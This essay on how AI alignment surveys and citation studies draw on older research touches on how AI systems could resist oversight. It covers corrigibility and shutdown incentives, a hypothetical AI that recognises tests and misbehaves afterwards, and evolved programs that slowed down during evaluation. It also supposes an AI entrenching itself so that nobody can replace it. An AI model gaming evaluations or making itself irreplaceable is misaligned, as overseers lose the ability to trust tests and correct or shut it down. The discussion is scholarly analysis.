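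Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who advised on that survey, also co-wrote a systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). Systematic reviewers publish their search terms and their reasons for rejecting papers so that others can check the process. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 papers in two academic databases and another 117 by following citations. They kept 383, or about one in seven.

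| | Ji and colleagues | Anwar and colleagues | Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI alignment | Safety and alignment of language models | Mostly peer-reviewed AI safety research |
| Selection of works | Not explained in the introduction | Related work for each challenge | Database search and citations |
| Size | Several hundred references | 18 challenges | 383 papers |
| Main divisions | Stages of alignment | Challenges | Types of risk |

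Ji and colleagues had clearly read the forums. Of 115 consecutive entries in their reference list, from Frankle to Kaplan, five are Alignment Forum posts and only two date from before 2000: Goodhart on monetary policy and a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning.

Most of the older works in their introduction concern human values. They describe several attempts by social psychologists to list people's values, including Shalom Schwartz's survey of 20 countries, which identified ten values that people seem to recognize everywhere. They also recommend social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, which is close to one of the connections in "Alignment Gaps".

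They could have taken this connection further. They repeat an example of how training a model on people's choices between two options can go wrong. Option A is always worth 1, while option B is worth 10 in 40% of cases and nothing otherwise. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though B is worth 4 on average. Political theorists call this the problem of intensity, which Robert Dahl discussed in 1956. Under majority rule, 60 people with a mild preference outvote 40 who care a great deal. One proposed remedy is to give everyone a limited number of votes to use on the questions that matter most to them, and AI developers could try the same with the people who rate a model's answers.

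### Mesa-optimization

Ji and colleagues credit mesa-optimization to the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues and cite two of the forum posts elsewhere. They mention two experiments, from 2019 and 2023, that suggest trained systems can plan implicitly. They cite nothing older for the idea.

Academic surveys translate some of the forum's vocabulary. Forum authors often separate "outer alignment" (whether the reward matches what the designer wants) from "inner alignment" (whether the trained system pursues what the reward specifies). Ji and colleagues report several criticisms of this distinction. In their scheme, outer alignment corresponds roughly to learning from feedback, and inner alignment to learning under distribution shift. Machine learning researchers have studied distribution shift for a long time, so a newcomer who knows only the forum's term can use this correspondence to find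 a large literature.

Failure under distribution shift is only an approximate match for mesa-optimization. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. This is a failure under distribution shift, but the agent may only have learned a habit of running to the right. A mesa-optimizer would search for ways to reach its goal, so it could also find ways around obstacles its designers had set up to stop it.

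A closer antecedent comes from research on meta-learning, or learning to learn. In 2001, eighteen years before anyone used the word "mesa-optimization", Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues trained a network on many different quadratic functions and then froze its weights. The network could still learn a new quadratic function from a few dozen examples, because training had produced a second learning process inside it.

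Hubinger and colleagues worried that the inner process might have a different goal, a danger Yudkowsky had earlier discussed under the name "optimization daemons". Hochreiter's network had no such conflict, since its inner procedure reduced the same errors that its training penalized. Readers could have learned which part of the idea was new from a survey that mentioned both lines of work.

Anwar and colleagues discuss mesa-optimization in their chapter on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They ask whether mesa-optimization makes this ability possible. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had shown in 2022 how it might.

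Suppose a prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, then ends with the question of what goes with 3. One way to answer is to start with the rule y = 0 × x and adjust the multiplier to reduce the errors. With a step size of 0.2, one step of gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, changes the multiplier to 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the answer is 2 × 3 = 6.

A simplified attention layer in a language model can reach the same answer without changing its weights. It multiplies each earlier y by the product of its x and the new x, adds the results and scales the total: 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. In effect, the layer trains a tiny model while it processes the prompt.

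This is much more like Hochreiter's network than like an AI with its own plans. The mechanism is enough to explain in-context learning, without any conflict of goals. Anwar and colleagues discuss the dangers of goal-directed behaviour in a different chapter, on AI agents, so they treat the two parts of the forum's idea separately.

### Corrigibility

Ji and colleagues include controllability among their four aims for aligned systems, and they treat corrigibility as part of it. They credit the idea of corrigibility to Soares and colleagues, and mention the off-switch game as a formal model of a similar problem.

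*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates several of Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility in terms of a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must not stop people from pressing it or try to get it pressed. Soares and colleagues also wanted the agent to pass these properties on to any agents it builds, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

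These conditions are difficult to meet together. If an agent values carrying out its plan at 10 and being shut down at 2, it has a reason to give up anything less than 8 to keep people away from the button. A designer could remove that reason by adding 8 to the value of being shut down, which is one of the "indifference" methods Larks had reviewed. If the designer adds more than 8, the agent has a reason to press the button itself. With exactly 8, the agent has no reason to interfere, but also no reason to repair a broken button.

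In 2015, Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their conditions for corrigibility. A decade later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* offered one, with a proof that it works even if the agent can see only part of its surroundings and can copy itself. The academic literature has therefore built on the 2015 paper.

In their introduction, Ji and colleagues trace corrigibility back only to 2015, although they mention a possible earlier source, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, in another context. They describe the laws, from a 1942 story, as perhaps the earliest exploration of how people and machines could live together. The laws require a robot to obey orders even at the cost of its own existence, so it would normally shut down when told to. But preventing harm to people takes priority over obedience, so a robot that expected someone to get hurt without its help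 would have to refuse. A corrigible AI would shut down anyway, since its judgement might be what needs correcting.

In a 1951 BBC lecture, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep thinking machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments. In a 1960 essay, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine could act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and argued that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), a mathematical paper, lists both works in its references, along with Soares and colleagues. Neither Turing nor Wiener explained in these works how a machine with an ordinary goal could acquire a reason to stop people from switching it off.

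Economists have studied a human version of that problem. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1989 that managers can make themselves expensive to replace by choosing investments that would be worth less under another manager. An AI could do something similar without touching its button, for example by reorganizing a hospital so that nothing works without it. It isn't obvious whether this would count as stopping people from pressing the button, so the designer of a corrigible agent would need to decide.

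Anwar and colleagues have no heading for corrigibility among their 18 challenges or the many topics within them, perhaps because they prefer problems that aren't speculative.

### What happened to agent foundations

The surveys also give little space to the rest of agent foundations. The one by Anwar and colleagues has no headings for decision theory, logical uncertainty or embedded agency. Ji and colleagues give the whole branch a few sentences, which cite MIRI's papers on logical induction and value learning but not the philosophers who worked on these questions earlier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites *Embedded Agency* in a sentence on agents with no clear boundary between themselves and their environment.

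A survey can also include a topic without conveying what it covers. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) takes its list of theoretical topics, including decision theory, from Soares. It describes decision theory as research to make language models decide in ways that are predictable and good for humanity. A reader could not tell from this description that the subject includes Newcomb's problem, or that philosophers disagree about the answer.

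The same list includes corrigibility, now described as a model's willingness to let its users correct it. Soares and colleagues meant correction by the system's creators. The difference matters because a bank, for example, would not want its AI to accept corrections from everyone who talks to it.

Anwar and colleagues state their preferences and reasons plainly, and leaving these topics out is reasonable, since people who train language models may have little use for theories of idealized agents. But surveys like these give academics from other fields few chances to notice earlier related work in agent foundations.

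They connect alignment with other fields in several places. They take their definition of alignment from a 2018 piece by Christiano and their definition of safety from Leveson's work on accidents. The chapter on social and political challenges opens with a guide to which other fields could help with each challenge. The guide is mainly about future work, but an economist or lawyer who follows it may recognize a problem their field already knows.

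### What a database search leaves out

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic publications. They looked for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a term for a stage in a system's life (such as "design", "train", "deploy" or "delete"), and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a motivation or applied only to one narrow use.

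The title of Wiener's essay, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", includes none of the terms for AI or safety, and many papers of that age have no abstract or keywords for a database to search. Searches are likely to miss other antecedents for the same reasons.

The databases also leave out forum posts and most preprints, which are papers posted online before or instead of peer review. The 2019 paper on mesa-optimization is a preprint. To find influential preprints, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh followed citations from 11 well-known papers, but they admit that this could miss a lot. They call LessWrong and the Alignment Forum central places for discussing AI safety in some communities, and say that a comprehensive analysis would include them. Their search also ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

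Corrigibility is one of the few forum ideas that appear in the review. The reviewers sorted the papers into eight types of risk and picked out highly cited examples of each. For "undesirable behavior", the smallest group, they chose a paper on corrigibility and another on agents that can change their own code. The largest group was about noise and unusual cases in data.

### How wide and how old is AI safety?

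Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh wrote the review to challenge the assumption that AI safety is mainly about preventing an existential catastrophe, not to trace forum ideas. The assumption overlooks decades of engineering, and they argue that it could also exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, give the public a false impression of the field, and turn people who doubt predictions of extinction against safety measures in general.

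To support this, they looked at which terms appear together in the titles and abstracts and found four clusters, each of which they compare with an older field. They compare research on agents that must learn under constraints with control theory, research on accurate classifiers with reliability engineering, and research on attacks with cybersecurity. They compare the last cluster, which concerns trust, accountability and people's wellbeing, with safety work in aviation and medicine.

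The papers show that many people work on AI safety without mentioning existential risk. We can't judge from them how large the existential-risk strand is by comparison, because the search excluded the forums where much of that work appears. The search terms also included "robust", which helps explain why so many of the papers are about coping with noisy data.

The claim that AI safety is older than its existential-risk strand rests on the comparisons with other fields, because the number of papers in the review only began to grow quickly in 2016. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* traces the existential-risk strand back to Turing and dates the shift to more rigorous work, with tools from decision theory and Bayesian statistics, to the 2000s. Whether engineers or futurists came first therefore depends partly on whether early speculation counts.

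Someone who worries about superintelligent AI could accept all of these comparisons and still deny that the older research is a precursor to their own. Engineers often judge reliability by testing. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, they can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once per 1,000 uses. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A superintelligent AI with its own goal might recognize the tests, pass all 3,000 and cause a disaster afterwards, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem.

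But this assumption can also fail with very simple systems. Ji and colleagues describe an experiment in which self-copying programs evolved to copy themselves more slowly during evaluation. These programs had nothing like human intelligence, yet they caused the same problem for anyone relying on the tests. Researchers can therefore anticipate some of the difficulties with much more capable systems by studying present ones. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh similarly point out that researchers apply concepts such as corrigibility to both near-term and long-term problems.

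Settling the dispute requires asking, for each idea, whether the older method would still work on a system that can predict how people will use that method. Reliability testing fails in the example above, but a backup power switch that the AI can't reach might still help. A general resemblance between a group of papers and a branch of engineering is too vague to answer that question for any particular idea.

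### Surveys from 2026

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) directly examines whether alignment researchers use older scholarship. Reviewers read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and scored the philosophical positions in each, without automated tools. They drew on philosophy, anthropology and sociology for their criteria. According to the abstract, disciplines with a long history of studying values are "seldom consulted" in alignment research.

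The reviewers started from four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, about training AI systems with human feedback or turning language models into helpful assistants. These are mainstream machine learning papers, mostly by researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so forum authors aren't the only ones who neglect older fields. Karma can't fully explain this neglect, since people who write for academic conferences have different incentives.

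*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) starts from an older field, game theory, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did with contracts. It covers methods for aligning models after their initial training and examines whether game theory gives each one a way to state the problem, a guarantee or a test. The survey describes earlier efforts of this kind as scattered across research communities. It should help people who train models, but its focus on post-training methods leaves less room for the forum's more theoretical questions, such as how programs should act when they can read each other's code.

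AI systems have also begun to write surveys for other AI systems. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes experiments in which AI research agents try to correct known faults in language models, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Before the research agents propose anything, four "librarian" agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web for earlier work so that the research agents can build on it "rather than reinvent it". The librarians write a survey that explains each method's main idea, when it is likely to help and how to reproduce it. They check the survey before they add to it, and the research agents can consult it and add their own entries as they work.

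This arrangement encourages uptake better than a conventional survey, because the agents have the earlier work in front of them when they choose a method. It is much less likely to turn up earlier work from other fields, because the librarians look for general safety training methods, methods for the particular fault, explanations of why the fault arises and how to measure it, and recent related work. An agent could learn every current technique for reducing sycophancy and still miss "A Theory of 'Yes Men'", a 1993 paper by the economist Canice Prendergast. He showed that when a manager judges employees' reports against her own opinion, they have a reason to tell her what they think she believes, so a firm may do better to weaken their incentives.

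## What citation and text studies show about the field

Measuring whether researchers used the earlier work named in a survey requires data from across the field, because the evidence is spread over thousands of later posts and papers. Nobody seems to have published a study that follows citations between forum posts and journal or conference papers, but several people have counted or mapped the field's output in other ways.

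### Sorting posts and papers by subject

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) collected both forum posts and papers because newcomers had trouble making sense of a field spread over several media. Leaving out the forums would have been a serious omission, because about half of the respondents in a 2022 survey called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research, according to *Unintentional AI Safety Research*.

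Kirchner and colleagues compared texts by meaning, as the newer search tools do, and sorted them into roughly these five groups: AI agents, tools such as language models, human values, governance, and the foundations of alignment. Theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv. A survey that covers only papers will therefore miss more work in agent foundations than in any other area.

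The groups show which texts are about similar things, but not whether one author had read another. A post on mild optimisation would probably be placed near Herbert Simon's work whether or not its author knew of him. Kirchner and colleagues also downloaded papers that alignment papers cite, which would have been a good start for studying where the field gets its ideas. But they used the cited papers only to train a program to tell alignment research from other work.

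### A database that excludes antecedents

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) catalogues about 930 works on the safety of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Riedel and Deibel tried to be comprehensive for only about 360 of these, the papers, books and reports that 17 safety organizations had produced since 2016. They wanted to help donors assess the organizations and to give later projects, such as a continuously updated review, a base to build on.

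Their counts of technical work for two years show how much depends on what one includes.

| Technical safety works | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, books and reports from safety organizations | 73 | 50 |
| Papers, books and reports from all organizations | 92 | 82 |
| With web content included | 125 | 161 |

If the last row covers all organizations, web content made up about a quarter of the works in 2019 and half in 2020. Riedel and Deibel mention a possible move from papers to posts, but they couldn't explain the fall in papers. They also included only blog posts they thought were well known in the community, and called their coverage of these posts "very haphazard".

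Riedel and Deibel included a work only if it was motivated by TAI safety. They left out anything its author would probably have written without that motivation, because they wanted to help people who share it find one another's work. Their rule allows a new paper on what Newcomb's problem means for AI design but excludes Robert Nozick's 1969 paper on the problem. It also excludes nearly every other antecedent of alignment research, since Nozick, Simon and R. A. Fisher would have written the same things if nobody had ever worried about AI.

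The database includes citation counts from Google Scholar but not the dates of the citations, so it can't show whether a work became more popular after a review mentioned it. The dates of the works can also mislead. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, is dated 2020, when a journal published it, but it had been available since at least 2017. Someone relying on the 2020 date would wrongly think the paper came out after the review by Everitt and colleagues.

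### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied collaboration between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who mostly work on present harms such as unfair decisions. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model judged relevant. Then they linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

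They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. Their figures for each field imply that, of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 join one of each. If the same people had collaborated at random, about 51 of every 100 links would have joined two people from the same field.

These figures cover only two groups, although 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had papers that matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left these authors' links out of the calculation or assigned each author to one group. The choice could matter a good deal because it affects more than half of the network.

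Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors are on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors, and removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces this figure to zero. But when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was 53%, and it also dropped to zero after the same removal. Most of the apparent fragility therefore arises because a few people write with many others, as they do in many fields. Better evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

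Co-authorship is a poor guide to reinvention because researchers can use a theorem without meeting the person who proved it, and can draw on the work of people who have died, such as Fisher. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social separation and could have missed influence through reading. They also left out preprints and forum posts.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of AI ethics and AI safety research, using the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They collected many of these papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups. They warn that when communities share venues without engaging with each other, one may "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing them.

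Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics papers both study interpretability, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance, while mesa-optimization appears almost only in safety papers. The two fields' abstracts have also become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. The fields may be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may simply be making everyone's prose more alike.

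The shared subjects are a sensible place to look for reinvention, but someone would still have to check whether the papers cite one another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded blog posts because these usually lack useful metadata, such as standardized author and date information. This isn't a great obstacle for LessWrong, at least. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of how its users discuss AI risk, is based on 901 posts that the researchers downloaded with their dates, votes and comments.

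### How old the references are

Another approach is to measure the age of the works that researchers cite. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) does this for two groups of researchers with similar problems. Both build programs that score the output of language systems. One group uses the scores to test a system and calls the programs evaluation metrics, while the other uses the scores to train a system and calls the programs reward models.

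Papers from 2025 on evaluation metrics cited work that was 5.0 years old on average, and 46.8% of their citations were to papers less than two years old. For papers on reward models, the figures were 3.6 years and 62.2%. Citations to older work had also been falling, especially among reward-model researchers. This fits the complaint that these researchers neglect what others learned about scoring text before large language models became popular. But part of the difference is probably harmless, since a younger and faster-moving field has less old work of its own to cite.

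A single old citation can also distort the average age. If a 2025 paper cites ten works that are each one year old, the average is one year. Replacing one of them with Fisher's 1922 paper raises the average to over 11 years, even if the citation is only a passing mention. The share of citations to recent work falls only from 100% to 90%.

Counting citations to and from the forums is harder. According to *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the sites offer no easy way to cite a post in an academic paper. Google Scholar has listed some EA Forum posts, and a commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* thought it found them because academics had cited them. If so, posts that no academic has cited are the most likely to be missing, along with their citations of older work. A proper count would have to use the links in the posts and also search for scholars' names,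 since forum authors often mention a scholar without linking to anything.

### How newcomers find out what to read

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine how the AI safety community maintains itself and passes on its ideas. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge, and they study its forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

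One illustration of how people enter the field is an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group that reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In her spare time, she reads the papers people post on the forums. At every stage the community suggests what to read next, so if nobody in it mentions an economist who studied her problem, she may never hear of him. For the same reason, a good reading list could reach a large share of newcomers. Because the student is imaginary, the example isn't evidence of how many people learn about the field this way.

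The study appeared in a critical collection. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors' view that a small group of industrialists constrains what mainstream computer scientists can publish. Ahmed also worked on a related project about alignment researchers' working habits, which Princeton CITP described as in progress. Such a study could ask researchers how they search for earlier work.

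Peer reviewers sometimes point out older work, but many alignment researchers never submit anything for review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers outside universities told the AI professor David Krueger that they didn't submit because everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The same article reports that some academics who study language software think newcomers to interpretability tend to "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with academic conferences. Other critics have made the same accusation, and here too there is no count of how often it happens.

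For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts open-ended questions in 2023 and early 2024, including whether the community had made any big mistakes. Future interviewers could ask people what they had read before writing particular posts, which is often the only way to tell reinvention from borrowing without credit.

### How much academics contribute

People in the safety community have often said that hardly anyone works on AI safety. In 2020 a forum author argued that this ignores academics whose work helps by accident. The author estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and multiplied this by the share of their work that is relevant to aligning AGI:

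relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Here C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also makes present systems safer. S is the share that aims directly to make present systems safer. SL is the part of all this short-term safety work that will also help with AGI.

Nobody knows these numbers, but invented ones show how the model works. If C is 80%, CS is 5%, S is 2% and SL is 10%, the relevant share is 0.6%, or 540 of 90,000 academics. The author assumed that work not aimed at AGI is worth 80% less, so the 540 are equivalent to 108 dedicated researchers. By the author's count, Larks's review for 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers, so on these numbers academia contributes about as much as the safety community. But if SL is 1% instead of 10%, the equivalent falls from 108 researchers to 11. The author had little confidence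 in the exact figures and claimed only that the academic contribution was probably of at least the same order as the community's.

One critic thought the community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the invented numbers, the 540 academics would then count as only 47 dedicated researchers, a discount of 91% instead of 80%. The critic argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else are unlikely to solve its core problems. As a check on the model, the author had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, but had also named two from the community in a single year that seemed more important. The author answered that the nine were just examples that came to mind, and agreed that weighting work by value would be better than counting researchers.

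The disagreement is mostly about whether research has to aim at alignment to help with it. Another commenter was unsure whether work done without AI risk in mind is 10% less useful or 98% less. The answer probably varies by problem. The mathematicians behind compressed sensing weren't trying to understand language models, but Elhage and colleagues used their theorem to get a limit on superposition. Formal verification may help less for now, as a third commenter argued, because proving that a program meets a specification requires a written specification, and nobody can yet write one for "doesn't manipulate us".

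More recent counts confirm that academics publish a lot on safety, at least for generative AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 438 papers on safety and reliability from academic institutions and 255 from companies between January 2020 and March 2025. Such papers made up 14% of the academic papers on generative AI and 20% of the corporate ones. The figures don't measure the papers' value, so the critic could accept them all.

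*Unintentional AI Safety Research* makes the more promising suggestion of systematically searching mainstream AI papers for results that happen to help with safety. Checking a random sample of papers on short-term safety would also replace the guess for SL with an estimate. But neither the search nor the 2020 model covers philosophers or economists.

### How to test whether a review worked

None of these studies can show that a review led anyone to an older work. They measure subjects, collaborators or the age of references, and the one database with a citation count for nearly every paper doesn't record when the citations were made. Even a dated citation would be weak evidence, because someone who cites Holmström and Milgrom on teachers' pay may have found them through Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield or in an economics course.

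*From Paperclips to Bombs* compares LessWrong posts from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, to see whether users wrote about different risks after the release. The researchers classified 884 posts by how closely each resembled two sets of 32 sample sentences. One set described abstract risks, such as tiny robots turning all matter into paperclips, and the other described tangible ones, such as people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content. After the release, posts shifted towards tangible risks. Most users wrote about both kinds, so the shift wasn't just due to separate camps growing or shrinking.

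The same method could compare citations before and after a review, but that comparison alone could attribute changes to the review that had other causes. A better test would also track citations to similar works that the review left out. For example, a researcher could list 40 older works relevant to alignment, 20 that the review names and 20 that it doesn't, with the two groups similar in age, field and how often alignment researchers cited them before the review.

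| Citations per 1,000 alignment posts and papers | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works the review names | 2 | 7 | +5 |
| Similar works it leaves out | 2 | 4 | +2 |

In this invented example, the best estimate of the review's effect is 3 extra citations per 1,000 posts and papers, not 5. Using rates instead of totals also avoids mistaking the field's growth for uptake.

The comparison could still mislead, because reviewers tend to name works that are already becoming popular, as Everitt and colleagues did with Goodhart's law. Citations to these works might have risen without the review. The researcher should check that citations to the two groups had followed the same trend for several years before the review.

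A reviewer could avoid this problem by writing entries on all 40 works, publishing a random 20, and holding back the rest for a year. The economists Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley ran a similar experiment on Wikipedia. They had new chemistry articles written, published a random half, and found that the wording of later scientific papers became more like that of the published articles. Arb Research's team was considering a continuously updated alignment survey, which would be well suited to such an experiment.

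Someone would also have to read the citing works, because an author may mention Holmström without using anything he found. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) offers a model for this step, though it studies research standards. Its plan, registered before the main study, is to draw at least 30 alignment papers at random from four subfields, not including agent foundations, and have two people check each paper for the same five features. In a study of uptake, two readers could record whether each author used the older work or only named it.

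The sample would have to be much larger than 30. If none of ten sampled papers uses a given older work, the true share that use it could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. With 300 papers, the upper limit falls to about 1.3%, which is still well above the rates in the table. A program would therefore have to search thousands of posts for links and names before anyone read the results.

Even then, the program would miss a researcher who reads an entry, learns that an economist has already answered the question and drops the project, because there would be no paper to find. To find these cases, someone would have to ask researchers which papers they had decided not to write.
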